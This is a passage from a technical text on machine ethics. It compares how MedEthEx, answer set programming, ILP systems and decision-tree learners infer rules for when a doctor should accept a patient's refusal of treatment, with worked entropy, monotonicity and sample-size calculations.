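Anderson and colleagues take the principle to support Ross's view that nonmaleficence carries more weight than beneficence, but it does so only in one sense. Any harm justifies challenging a refusal that is not fully autonomous, whereas a loss of benefit must be significant to justify a challenge. In the refusal dilemma, however, preventing harm and doing good never favour opposite actions, so no training case could have taught the program which should take priority when they conflict.

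### Default rules and exceptions

People tend to state moral rules more simply than MedEthEx does. They say that a doctor should accept a refusal, and add exceptions when they come up. Dyoub and colleagues call such rules default rules and recommend answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming suited to them. A default and one exception take two lines:

```
accept(P)    :- refuses(P), not try_again(P).
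try_again(P) :- impaired(P), harm(P).
```

Here "impaired" means that the refusal is not fully autonomous, and "harm" means that accepting it would lead to some harm. "Not" is negation as failure, so "not try_again(P)" holds whenever the program cannot prove try_again(P). If the program's only fact is that Ann refuses treatment, it concludes that the doctor should accept. If someone adds that her refusal is impaired and that accepting it would lead to harm, the program withdraws that conclusion and concludes that the doctor should try again.

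Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because new information can remove an earlier conclusion. MedEthEx's clauses contain no negation as failure, so adding a clause can only add verdicts. This is why the facial growth case required both a new clause and a change to the virus clause. In the default version, the same case requires only one more exception, for an impaired refusal that would deprive the patient of a significant benefit. The resulting three rules give the same verdict as MedEthEx's principle in all 18 cases.

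The drawback of this convenience is that the program accepts the refusal if nobody records a harm. MedEthEx's principle may do the same when a scorer misses a harm and enters 0.

ASP also has a way of representing a dilemma that the rules leave open. The solutions of an ASP program are its answer sets, each of which is a set of statements that can hold together under the rules. A program may have one answer set, several or none. If one rule tells the doctor to accept unless she should try again, and another tells her to try again unless she should accept, there are two answer sets, one for each action. A constraint, which is a rule with no head, can forbid combinations:

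```
:- accept(P), try_again(P).
```

This line excludes any answer set that recommends both actions for the same patient. A similar constraint on "supersedes" would expose the contradictions in MedEthEx's principle outside the refusal dilemma.

### How other learners search

MedEthEx searches top-down, starting with a rule that is too general and making it more specific. A bottom-up learner starts from the examples and generalises them. Golem, a system from 1990, takes two examples and keeps only what they have in common. The cancer and facial growth cases share an impaired refusal and a treatment that offers at least some benefit. The virus case also has both features, but the correct action there is to accept the refusal. A bottom-up learner would therefore have to keep the first two cases in separate clauses, as MedEthEx does. Cropper and Dumančić report that bottom-up methods are typically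 very fast but tend to produce unnecessarily long rules.

#### Progol

Progol, which dates from 1995 and predates MedEthEx, combines both directions. It picks a positive example that no clause covers yet and builds the most specific clause that explains it, known as the bottom clause. For the antibiotic patient, the bottom clause might list his religion, his infection, the drug, the likelihood of death and his fully autonomous decision. Progol then searches for a shorter clause made from these conditions, starting with the most general and using the other examples to guide the search. It adds the clause it finds to its hypothesis, removes the positive examples that the clause covers, and repeats the process with another positive example.

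The bottom clause limits the search, because Progol never considers a condition that is irrelevant to the example. The user narrows the search further with mode declarations, which specify the predicates that may appear in a clause, how often they may appear and what types of argument they take. A badly chosen set of declarations can exclude the right rule. For example, if the declarations omit autonomy, Progol cannot find the antibiotic clause.

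Progol learns one clause at a time, so it cannot guarantee that the full set of clauses is the shortest possible. MedEthEx works in a similar way, but this causes no problem on its eight examples, because its four clauses contain eight bounds that have an effect and no principle built from lower bounds could fit those examples with fewer.

#### ILASP

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) learns complete ASP programs, including defaults, exceptions and constraints. Its examples differ in form from MedEthEx's. As *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, an ILASP example lists statements that an answer set must contain and statements that it must not, and can also include its own facts. For the virus patient, the facts would describe his refusal, and the example would require "accept" and rule out "try again".

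A positive example requires at least one answer set to fit it, and a negative example requires that none does. ILASP can therefore learn both what may happen and what must happen. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) calls learners of what may happen brave and learners of what must happen cautious, and describes ILASP as combining them. In ethics, a teacher could use this to distinguish permissible actions from obligatory ones. If both accepting and trying again are acceptable for some patient, the teacher can give two positive examples with the same facts, whereas MedEthEx's scheme requires the teacher to name a single preferable action.

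When several hypotheses fit, ILASP returns an optimal one, usually the shortest. Recent versions find the best current hypothesis, identify an example it fails to cover, and work out a constraint that any correct hypothesis must satisfy. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, point out that ILASP3, the version they compared, has to list every permitted rule before it starts, and so struggles when rules have many conditions.

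#### Popper

Cropper and Morel built Popper to avoid listing all the rules in advance. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science proceeds by refuting hypotheses. The system repeatedly generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples and, if the hypothesis fails, uses the failure to rule out related ones.

Suppose Popper is learning when to accept a refusal and first tries "always accept". This rule covers the cancer patient, for whom accepting is wrong, so it is too general. Adding clauses could only make it accept more refusals, so Popper discards all such hypotheses without testing them. Next it might try "accept if the refusal is fully autonomous". This rule does not cover the virus patient, so it is too specific. Popper discards every version with an extra condition, such as "accept if the refusal is fully autonomous and no harm follows", because they would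 not cover him either.

In this way, one failed test can eliminate a large part of the search. In two of Cropper and Morel's experiments, the search spaces contained roughly 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ possible rules. If the space contains a solution, Popper is guaranteed to find one with the fewest conditions and conclusions in total. This guarantees only that the rule is as short as possible, and the shortest rule that fits a handful of moral cases may still be wrong about the next case.

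The original version of Popper could not handle mislabelled examples. In their later comparison of systems, Cropper and Dumančić list Popper as handling noise and supporting predicate invention, which means introducing a concept that nobody supplied. They illustrate this with a learner that knows only "mother" and "father" and has to define "grandparent". Without a new concept, it needs four rules, one for each combination. If it invents a concept equivalent to "parent", it needs only three shorter rules. An ethical learner might similarly invent a concept for a condition that recurs in several clauses, but an ethicist would then have to work out what the concept meant.

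### Recent work

Most ILP systems start each task with only the inputs the user provides. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) instead presents the Neural Rule Inducer, a neural network trained on millions of artificial logical formulas. Given the examples of a new task, it calculates statistics for each possible condition, uses them to predict which conditions belong in the rule, and returns a readable rule without further training. The rule is in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands", as is MedEthEx's principle.

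A learner of this kind could save ethicists from writing mode declarations. But when several rules fit the same few cases, which one the network selects depends on patterns it learned from artificial formulas. Readers can still inspect the rule, but they cannot read those patterns as they could a declaration.

Other work extends the kinds of data and rules that ILP can handle. *Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) combines ILP with solvers for logical constraints that include arithmetic. A natural application is learning numerical thresholds such as "autonomy ≥ 3", which have long been difficult for ILP. According to Cropper and Dumančić, systems built purely on ASP have trouble with real numbers because they usually have to expand every rule into a finite list of instances first. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) aims to learn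 rules directly from raw sequences, without requiring people to translate them into logical facts by hand.

*Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) extends the learning of ASP programs to possibilistic rules, which carry a degree of certainty. In the refusal dilemma, such a program could assign high certainty to the antibiotic clause and lower certainty to the more speculative virus clause. MedEthEx applies both clauses without distinction, so its recommendations don't show the user how certain the underlying clause is.

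## How a decision tree learns from the same cases

For the refusal dilemma, a decision tree might first test whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, then check for harm or benefit. Each path through these tests ends at a leaf, which gives the verdict. Each path is therefore an if-then rule, so a tree can express the same principle as MedEthEx's four clauses.

The learner needs a table with one row per case. Here each row records whether the refusal is fully autonomous, the levels of harm and lost benefit, and the correct verdict. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, acknowledges that trees of this kind lack the expressive power of first-order logic, which can describe relationships such as the one between a patient and an heir. In exchange, the learning procedure is much simpler.

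### Choosing a question

Most tree learners work from the top down. They choose a question, divide the cases by their answers, and repeat this on each group until all the cases in a group have the same verdict. There are usually far too many possible trees to compare them all, so Quinlan's program ID3 picks the question that looks best at each step and never revises that choice.

ID3 compares questions by means of entropy, which measures how uncertain the verdict is within a group of cases. If a proportion p₁ of the cases in group D have one verdict and a proportion p₂ have the other, the entropy is:

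```
Info(D) = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂
```

The result is in bits. It is 0 if every case has the same verdict and 1 if the verdicts divide evenly. A question T splits D into smaller groups D₁, D₂ and so on. Its information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

```
Gain(D, T) = Info(D) − Σ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × Info(Dᵢ)
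```

CART, a similar learner from 1984, uses only questions with two answers and usually measures Gini impurity, 1 − p₁² − p₂², instead of entropy. Gini impurity is the probability of giving a random case from the group the wrong verdict if we pick the verdict at random, using the two verdicts' shares of the group, p₁ and p₂, as the probabilities.

### A tree for all 18 cases

Anderson and colleagues report no decision tree for the refusal dilemma. The trees below are new and were calculated by hand from their cases, using Quinlan's formulas. Most of the 18 verdicts come from MedEthEx's principle, so the first tree can only show whether Quinlan's method recovers that principle.

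Accepting is correct in 11 cases and trying again in 7. The entropy is −(11/18) log₂(11/18) − (7/18) log₂(7/18) = 0.964 bits.

| Question | Cases by answer (accept / try again) | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Is the refusal fully autonomous? | Yes 9/0, no 2/7 | 0.582 |
| How much harm would follow? | None 5/1, some 3/3, severe 3/3 | 0.081 |
| How much benefit would the patient lose? | None 4/2, some 4/2, significant 3/3 | 0.019 |

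The nine fully autonomous refusals all have the same verdict, so their entropy is 0. The other nine have an entropy of 0.764. Each group contains half the cases, so the average entropy is 0.382 and the gain is 0.964 − 0.382 = 0.582. The tree therefore splits on autonomy first.

Among the nine refusals that are not fully autonomous, asking about harm gains 0.458 bits and asking about benefit gains 0.152, so harm comes next. All six cases with any harm have the verdict "try again". In the three cases without harm, a question about benefit separates the verdicts completely. After merging answers that lead to the same verdict, the tree is:

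```
Is the refusal fully autonomous?
  yes: accept
  no:  Would accepting it lead to any harm?
         yes: try again
         no:  Would the patient lose a significant benefit?
                yes: try again
                no:  accept
```

This tree expresses the same principle that MedEthEx learned. Each leaf matches one of the principle's four clauses. Several cases satisfy two clauses, but each case reaches only one leaf. Using Gini impurity produces the same tree. No smaller tree could fit all 18 cases, because the verdict depends on all three duties and the tree tests each of them only once.

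Gain measures how well a question sorts a particular set of cases, so the order of the questions does not rank the duties by moral importance. Benefit has a gain of only 0.019 at the top of the tree, yet the verdict on the man with the facial growth depends entirely on how much surgery would improve his life.

### Stopping and pruning

A learner that keeps adding questions until all the cases in each group have the same verdict will also fit any errors in its training data. Quinlan first considered requiring a minimum gain for every question, but a threshold high enough to exclude irrelevant features also excluded relevant ones. He had more success with a chi-square test, which checks whether an apparent connection between a question and the verdict could easily be due to chance. With this test, ID3 adds a question only if it can reject chance as the explanation with high confidence, such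 as 99%. If no question passes, the leaf gets the majority verdict of the cases that reach it.

In the 18 cases, the question about autonomy passes this test. Its chi-square statistic is 11.5, above the 6.6 required for a question with two answers. Among the remaining nine cases, the question about whether any harm would follow scores only 5.1, and the question about a significant benefit scores lower. The tree would therefore stop after one question, accepting every fully autonomous refusal and challenging all others. It would get 16 cases right, and one of its two errors would be the virus case.

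Quinlan warns against using the test when expected counts are very small, as they are here. Even with more data, a test designed to filter out mistakes can also filter out real exceptions, and an exception may be morally important even if few cases illustrate it.

C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, prunes its trees after growing them. It replaces each subtree that adds little to predictive accuracy with a single leaf. Quinlan advises against using the unpruned trees, and this is sensible for data such as hospital records, which contain misdiagnoses and faulty measurements. But when ethicists have discussed and agreed on every training case, there is a good argument for leaving the tree unpruned.

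Counting errors also treats every error as equally bad. In the refusal dilemma, wrongly accepting a refusal may lead to the patient's death, while wrongly trying again leads only to an unwelcome conversation. ID3's predecessor, the Concept Learning System of Hunt, Marin and Stone (1966), could represent this difference because it assigned a cost to each kind of misclassification. It also assigned a cost to finding out the answer to each question. ID3 replaced these costs with information gain.

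### Four cases and a tie

With only MedEthEx's four training cases, a tree learner may or may not reach the same principle. Two of the correct verdicts are "accept" and two are "try again", so the entropy is exactly 1 bit. With yes-or-no questions, the gains are:

| Question | Yes | No | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous? | Antibiotic | Virus, cancer, facial growth | 0.311 |
| Severe harm? | Antibiotic | Virus, cancer, facial growth | 0.311 |
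| Any harm? | Antibiotic, cancer | Virus, facial growth | 0 |
| Significant benefit lost? | Antibiotic, facial growth | Virus, cancer | 0 |

The antibiotic patient is the only one whose refusal is fully autonomous, and also the only one who faces severe harm. Either fact could explain why the worker should accept his refusal, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

If the tie falls to autonomy, the learner goes on to ask about harm and benefit, and it produces the tree above, which is right in all 18 cases. If the tie falls to harm, the result is very different:

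```
Would accepting the refusal lead to severe harm?
  yes: accept
  no:  Would it lead to any harm?
         yes: try again
         no:  Would the patient lose a significant benefit?
                yes: try again
                no:  accept
```

This tree also fits all four training cases, but it doesn't test for autonomy and is right in only 11 of the 18 cases, no better than a rule of accepting every refusal. Under this tree, the doctor should try again if a confused patient would suffer some harm, but accept his decision if the same patient would probably die.

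ID3 would split on harm without a tie, because it gives each level of a feature its own branch. The antibiotic case (severe harm) and the cancer case (some harm) would each be alone on a branch. This split gains 0.5 bits of information, compared with 0.311 for autonomy. No training case combines no harm with no lost benefit, so ID3 marks that leaf "null" and gives no verdict there. The resulting tree gets nine cases right and seven wrong, and leaves two undecided.

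### Corrections to information gain

Quinlan knew that information gain favours features with many values. He describes a medical problem in which it selected the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, although specialists thought other features more relevant. C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by the split information, which measures how finely a question divides the cases regardless of their verdicts:

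```
Split(D, T) = −Σ (|Dᵢ| / |D|) × log₂(|Dᵢ| / |D|)
Gain ratio  = Gain(D, T) / Split(D, T)
```

The three-way question about harm has a split information of 1.5 bits, so its gain ratio is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.333. The gain ratio for autonomy is 0.311 / 0.811 = 0.384. C4.5 picks the question with the highest ratio among those with at least average gain, so it would pick autonomy.

However, C4.5 normally turns a numerical feature into a yes-or-no test by choosing a threshold. "Severe harm?" divides the four cases exactly as "fully autonomous?" does, so the two features tie again. A later change, which Quinlan describes in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, happens to break the tie. It penalizes numerical features because a learner that can choose among several thresholds is more likely to find one that fits by luck. If a feature has N different values, its gain falls by log₂(N − 1)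 / |D|, where |D| is the number of cases. Harm has three values in the four cases, so the penalty is log₂(2) / 4 = 0.25 and the gain drops from 0.311 to 0.061. Autonomy has only two values, so it has no penalty.

The modified C4.5 formula therefore selects autonomy, and a tree grown without a stopping rule gives the right verdict in all 18 cases. But the formula selects autonomy because the scale has fewer levels for it, which has nothing to do with ethics. If the ethicists had recorded three levels of autonomy in the four stories, this advantage could disappear.

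Quinlan tested the change on 20 databases. On average, it reduced the error rate by 4% and tree size by 12%. On the smallest database, with 57 cases, the error rate rose from 16.7% to 19.1%.

*An Empirical Comparison of Selection Measures for Decision-Tree Induction* (Mingers, 1989) found in experiments in four domains that the measure used to choose questions affected a tree's size but not its accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same even when features were chosen at random. This does not hold with four training cases, where the tree gets either 11 or 18 verdicts right depending on its first question.

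### Teaching cases are not a sample

ID3 calculates information as if new cases will have the same mix of verdicts as the training set. This is reasonable if the training set is a large sample of past cases. Quinlan designed ID3 for problems with many features and many examples. In one of his chess experiments, he trained trees on a random 20% of 715 positions, or about 143 compared with the four cases here, and they correctly classified over 84% of the rest.

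Quinlan also describes training sets for which an expert picks instructive examples and avoids redundant ones. MedEthEx's four stories are a set of this kind. Their proportions reflect what Anderson and colleagues wanted to teach, and are weak evidence of how often patients refuse treatment freely.

This matters when an answer is missing. Suppose a nurse does not know whether a patient's family has pressured him to refuse, and accepting his refusal would lead to some harm. Quinlan's method follows both branches of the tree and weights each by its share of the training cases. If the learner built the correct tree from the four stories, "accept" gets a quarter of the weight and "try again" gets three quarters. If it built the same tree from all 18 cases, each verdict gets half, so the recommendation for the same patient changes from "try again" to a tie. MedEthEx's interface handles this better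 because it prompts the nurse to find out.

An expert who chooses the cases can also add one that breaks the tie between harm and autonomy. Suppose a fifth patient has the same infection as the antibiotic patient but refuses the drug because he is in too much pain to think clearly, and the ethicists agree that the doctor should try again. Severe harm now appears with both verdicts. The information gain for autonomy becomes 0.322 bits, while the gain for the three-way question about harm falls to 0.171. With yes-or-no questions, the algorithm learns the correct tree from the five cases. But the expert has to notice the tie before she can write a case that breaks it.

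### Making the tree monotone

The harm-first tree goes wrong because standard tree learning has no information about whether a reason counts for or against an action. The learner can rank harm from none to some to severe, but it can still produce a tree in which greater harm makes a doctor less willing to try again.

MedEthEx does rule this out. Its clauses contain only lower bounds on the duty differentials, so strengthening a duty's support for an action can never turn the verdict against that action. MedEthEx does better than the harm-first tree because of this restriction, not because of its extra negative examples. When a tree is trained on all eight of MedEthEx's examples, with the duty differentials as features, four questions tie at 0.138 bits, and one of them would make an action preferable because it does far worse on nonmaleficence.

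A tree can have the same restriction. A monotone tree for the refusal dilemma must meet two conditions:

- More harm or a greater loss of benefit never changes "try again" to "accept".
- A fully autonomous refusal never gets "try again" if an otherwise identical refusal that is not fully autonomous gets "accept".

One way to use these conditions is to work out, before growing the tree, what each training verdict implies. The antibiotic patient's refusal is fully autonomous and he has the most to lose, so accepting it means the worker should accept every fully autonomous refusal. This settles eight more cases. The virus verdict settles one more, in which the refusal is not fully autonomous but nothing is at stake. The cancer and facial growth verdicts together settle three, all as "try again".

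The learner now has verdicts for 16 cases instead of four. Autonomy has the highest information gain by a wide margin, at 0.518 bits. The learner reproduces the correct tree when it uses yes-or-no questions. The conditions do not determine the verdicts in the last two cases, in which the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm but bring no other benefit. The tree gives "try again" for both, as MedEthEx does, but the tree's answer comes from how the learner chooses questions.

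Adding implied cases does not guarantee a monotone tree on larger problems, because the learner could still break the conditions where it has no cases. A stricter learner would also reject any question that led to a violation.

Someone has to decide whether each feature counts for or against an action, and philosophers disagree about whether a feature always counts the same way. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe particularism, the view that the role of a feature in one situation depends on the other features present. A particularist might say that enjoyment usually counts in favour of an action but counts against it when the enjoyment comes from someone else's pain. In the refusal dilemma, assuming a fixed direction seems safe for harm, because severe harm is plainly a stronger reason than mild harm to talk to the patient again. A feature such as the patient's age may not have a fixed direction.

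### Searching for the best whole tree

A learner that chooses one question at a time can miss useful combinations. In the four training cases, "any harm?" and "significant benefit lost?" each have a gain of 0, but together they fit all four verdicts, because accepting is right when the two answers are the same. This is absurd as a moral rule, but in other problems the overlooked combination may be correct.

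An optimal-tree method instead searches for the best complete tree. The usual aim, according to *Shattering Inequalities for Learning Optimal Decision Trees* (2023), is to minimise the number of training errors, sometimes with a penalty for complexity. In its simplest form, the method minimises:

```
training errors + α × number of questions
```

The number α sets how many errors a question has to prevent to be worth including. For the 18 cases, the best tree has three questions if α is below 1. If α is between 1 and 5, it has only the question about autonomy and misclassifies two cases. If α is above 5, it has no questions and its output is always to accept the refusal. The choice of α therefore determines whether the tree keeps the exception for the virus patient.

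In *Optimal Classification Trees*, Bertsimas and Dunn (2017) find such trees by mixed-integer optimisation, so here integer programming does produce readable rules. In outline, each decision is a variable equal to 0 or 1: whether a question occupies a given position in the tree, whether a case ends at a given leaf, and which verdict the leaf gives. Constraints ensure that each position has at most one question and that each case follows the branches that match its answers. A solver then looks for the values that give the lowest total.

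The problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large instance quickly. But Bertsimas and Dunn estimate that better algorithms and hardware together made solvers 800 billion times faster in 25 years. They tested their method on 53 datasets and found it practical for datasets with thousands of cases. On new cases, its trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART's.

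The advantage rose to 3 to 5 points when a question could combine several features, such as whether a weighted sum of harm and lost benefit exceeds a threshold. For ethics, the drawback is that such questions are harder to read and bring back the numerical weights between duties that Anderson and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Later work has mainly made the search faster. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (Aghaei, Gómez and Vayanos, 2025) reports 29% shorter training times than the best comparable methods and up to 8% better accuracy on new cases. The search is still slow on large datasets.

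Computing time hardly matters for a handful of moral cases, but optimisation does not supply the information those cases lack. A tree needs at least three yes-or-no questions to fit the four training cases, and ten trees with exactly three questions fit them. All ten are optimal by the formula above if α is small. Two of them are right in all 18 cases, one in 17, one in 14 and the other six in only 11. A solver may return any of the ten unless the user gives it another criterion.

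Monotonicity can be that criterion. Of the ten trees, only the two that are right in all 18 cases satisfy both conditions, and they differ only in whether they test harm or benefit second. An optimal-tree method can include such conditions directly. Aghaei and colleagues count this flexibility among its advantages over step-by-step learners, although their example is a fairness constraint. For a small set of agreed cases, being able to add moral constraints probably matters more than the extra accuracy measured on large datasets.

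### Use in machine ethics

Tolmeijer and colleagues' 2020 survey of 48 ethical machines lists only one that uses decision trees. *A New Architecture for Making Moral Agents Based on C4.5 Decision Tree Algorithm* (Azad-Manjiri, 2014) describes this system, which applies C4.5 to the four principles of biomedical ethics, using ethicists' judgements on a range of medical cases. Like MedEthEx, it advises healthcare workers facing ethical dilemmas. It takes numerical descriptions of cases and, according to the survey, can explain its output.

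C4.5 learns which combinations of features go with which verdicts, as it would for a medical diagnosis, and it assigns no utilities. The survey describes decision trees as a method that computes expected utility, which is true of the trees that decision analysts draw to compare the likely results of their options, but not of the trees C4.5 builds.

Azad-Manjiri reports that the system learned ethics well, but Tolmeijer and colleagues record no evaluation of it and list no implementation details or code. The system therefore provides little evidence on whether C4.5 can learn sound moral rules from few cases. A useful test would include cases that ethicists had judged independently, some of them cases in which severe harm and a fully autonomous refusal do not occur together.

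## Why a few examples can be enough

Verdicts on four cases logically imply nothing about the other 14. Each of those 14 could be "accept" or "try again", so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to complete the list, all consistent with the ethicists' verdicts. MedEthEx still produces a single, plausible completion, so something other than the examples must have excluded the other 16,383.

### Inductive bias

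Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the examples. The term does not imply prejudice. A learner with no inductive bias could only repeat the verdicts in its examples.

Part of the bias comes from what a learner can express. *Learning Higher-Order Programs without Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2021) calls this language bias, defines it as predefined restrictions on the possible hypotheses, and notes that most ILP systems have it. MedEthEx restricts clauses to setting lower bounds on duty differentials.

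A learner also needs a way to choose among the rules it can express. Popper favours short programs, and ID3 favours questions with high information gain. MedEthEx looks for the least specific principle that fits the cases so far. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation favours clauses that constrain as few duties as possible, and they point out that other sets of clauses would also have covered all the positive cases.

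Unlike a preference for short or loosely constrained rules, the restriction to lower bounds makes the moral assumption that harm, lost benefit and autonomy each count in a fixed direction.

### Counting the rules that remain

As before, a rule is monotone if a stronger reason for an action never turns the verdict against it. The counts that follow are a new calculation from the 18 cases, not one by Anderson and colleagues.

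Before anyone labels a case, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules, counting two rules as the same if they give the same 18 verdicts. Only 175 of them are monotone. For the nine refusals that are not fully autonomous, a monotone rule has a threshold of lost benefit at each of the three levels of harm, above which the worker should try again. The threshold can't rise as harm increases, which leaves 20 possible patterns of verdicts. The nine fully autonomous refusals also have 20 possible patterns, and 175 of the 400 pairs of patterns satisfy the condition on autonomy.

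The table adds the training cases one at a time.

| Verdicts known | Possible rules | Possible monotone rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262,144 | 175 |
| Antibiotic | 131,072 | 20 |
| Antibiotic, virus | 65,536 | 16 |
| Antibiotic, virus, cancer | 32,768 | 6 |
| All four | 16,384 | 3 |

If we assume the rule is monotone, the four verdicts also determine 12 of the other 14 cases, as they did for the monotone tree. Without that assumption, each verdict only halves the number of possible rules.

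The two open cases are refusals that are not fully autonomous. The treatment's only benefit would be to prevent some harm in one case and severe harm in the other. One of them is the patient's refusal of stitches. A monotone rule can accept both refusals, challenge both, or challenge only the one that would lead to severe harm.

Monotonicity eliminates more of the possible rules than the verdicts do. It reduces their number by a factor of about 1,500 before the first verdict, and the four verdicts then reduce the remainder by a factor of 58.

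### How MedEthEx settles the last two cases

MedEthEx gives "try again" for both open cases because of the clause it learned from the cancer case, which requires the action to be better on nonmaleficence and sets no condition on beneficence. The cancer patient would lose some benefit as well as suffer some harm, so a more cautious learner could have required the action to be better on both duties. If that learner set every bound at the training case's own score, it would reproduce the 12 settled verdicts and give no verdict on the two open cases. MedEthEx omits the condition on beneficence because no negative example makes it necessary.

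This choice also weakens Anderson and colleagues' claim that the principle supports Ross's ranking of nonmaleficence above beneficence. If the worker accepted the refusal in both open cases, the loss of a significant benefit would justify trying again, but harm alone, however severe, never would. That rule fits all four training cases equally well, and by the same reasoning it would give beneficence more weight. The apparent support for Ross therefore comes from the program's preference for fewer conditions, not from the ethicists' four verdicts.

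Each of the two rival rules needs at least five clauses of lower bounds, against MedEthEx's four, so a learner that minimized the number of clauses would also have rejected them. But needing more clauses is no reason to think a rule morally wrong. When the harm is severe, "try again" seems clearly right regardless. It is less obviously right when a patient in pain risks only a mild infection, and someone should ask the ethicists about that case.

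### How many cases learning theory requires

Learning theory has a standard formula for the number of training cases that is enough for a learner whose rule fits all its examples. It assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the rule will later face. The argument has three steps:

1. Take a rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. The probability that it fits m random training cases is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
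2. If the learner chooses among |H| rules, the probability that any rule this bad fits all m cases is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Require that probability to be no more than δ, and solve for m.

The result is:

```
m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))
```

For MedEthEx, each clause has three bounds and each bound can take nine values, from −4 to 4, so there are 9³ = 729 possible clauses and about 1.17 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose four of them. With an error rate of at most 10% (ε = 0.1) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives (23.18 + 3.00) / 0.1, or about 262 random cases, compared with the four cases MedEthEx had.

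Choosing a smaller set of rules helps, though less than one might expect, because the formula uses the logarithm of its size.

| Set of rules | Number of rules | Random cases sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of four lower-bound clauses | 1.17 × 10¹⁰ | 262 |
| Any verdicts on the 18 cases | 262,144 | 155 |
| Monotone rules on the 18 cases | 175 | 82 |

The first row is larger than the second because many sets of clauses differ only on scores that the refusal dilemma cannot produce.

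Much of the gap between 262 and four comes from the size of the domain. The formula guarantees that 262 cases are enough, but it holds for any number of possible cases, however often each one occurs, and here there are only 18. If all 18 were equally common, a random sample would include every one of them after about 63 draws on average, and the program could then look up each verdict in a list.

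The choice of cases also matters. If someone picked four distinct cases at random and labelled them with MedEthEx's own principle, only 44 of the 3,060 possible selections (1.4%) would leave three or fewer monotone rules. All 44 include a case with the same scores as the antibiotic story. Whoever chose the four stories already knew roughly where the decision changes from "accept" to "try again".

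However, a set of teaching cases lacks the guarantee that a random sample provides. Nobody knows how often each of the 18 cases occurs in a hospital, so the four stories give no upper limit on how often the principle would be wrong about real patients. Both calculations also assume that the correct rule is one the learner considers. If the right verdict sometimes depends on something the scores omit, such as how easily a false rumour can be corrected, more cases of the same kind won't help.

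### When several rules fit equally well

Machine learning researchers call the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) argues that it makes little sense for a learner to return a single "optimal" model when such a set exists. The paper presents TreeFARMS, a program that lists the complete set for sparse trees (trees with few questions), and describes this as the first complete enumeration of its kind on real-world data. Generating every possible tree would take far too long, so TreeFARMS uses mathematical bounds to prove that large parts of the search contain no good tree, skips them, and stores the remaining trees in a compact form.

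With the whole set of trees, a user can check how much a feature's importance varies from tree to tree. For example, ten three-question trees fit the four training cases of the refusal dilemma, but only four of them include a question about autonomy. If a solver returned only one of the other six, the user would not see that a tree with autonomy as its first question fits the training cases equally well.

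TreeFARMS also lets users examine how the set changes when they remove some of the data. For the monotone rules, removing one training case at a time gives:

| Case removed | Monotone rules that fit the other three |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Antibiotic | 39 |
| Virus | 7 |
| Cancer | 6 |
| Facial growth | 6 |

The antibiotic case is by far the most influential, and its autonomy score is open to dispute. If a scorer decided that the religious refusal was not fully autonomous but kept the verdict "accept", no monotone rule would fit all four cases, though the learner would at least fail visibly.

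An advisory program could use all three monotone rules. In the 16 of 18 cases where they agree, it could present their verdict as determined by the examples. In the other two, it could tell the nurse that the examples don't determine the answer.

### Choosing the next case

The set also indicates which case to show the ethicists next. Only a case on which the remaining rules disagree can narrow the set. If the rules all agree on a case, an unexpected verdict would still show that something in the assumptions is wrong.

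In the refusal dilemma, the stitches patient is the better of the two open cases to ask about first. If the ethicists answer "try again", monotonicity implies the same verdict for severe harm, and only one rule remains. If they answer "accept", they also have to judge the severe harm case. If they started with severe harm, the likely answer, "try again", would leave two rules.

The stitches patient would have been a better training case than the cancer patient. If he had replaced the cancer patient, with the verdict "try again", the four training cases would have determined the verdicts in all 18 cases by monotonicity alone, and the program's preference for few conditions would no longer have mattered. No set of three cases could do this, and no other set of four.

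Learners that pick their own questions often look for one that splits the remaining rules about evenly, so that either answer removes about half. The virus case is a good first question by this standard, since 110 of the 175 monotone rules accept the refusal and 65 don't. The antibiotic case looks like a poor one, with 20 rules accepting and 155 challenging. Identifying a single rule this way could take eight questions or more in the worst case, because seven yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 2⁷ = 128 rules.

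But the antibiotic case was the most useful of the four because the correct answer was the rare one. That answer would hardly have surprised a medical ethicist, who starts from the view that a competent adult may refuse treatment. A program that treats all 175 rules as equally likely lacks this knowledge, so it chooses worse questions than an expert would.

### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

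In all these calculations, a person had to supply the assumption that harm counts against accepting a refusal. A language model might supply such assumptions instead, because it is trained on a great deal of text about harm, patients and consent. Several groups have tried this on problems outside ethics.

#### Trees written without data

In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024) gave language models the feature names, the outcome to predict and one example tree on another subject. The models saw no training data and had to write a tree with at most two levels of questions.

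The comparison used 15 datasets with at most 500 cases each. The researchers trained optimal classification trees, which Bertsimas and Dunn introduced, on two thirds of each dataset and tested both kinds of tree on the rest. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

The trees written without data were worse on average than the trained trees. Their median F1 score was lower by 0.15 for OpenAI's o1-preview, 0.18 for GPT-4o, 0.20 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.22 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did better than the trained trees on four of the 15 datasets (27%), by up to 0.17.

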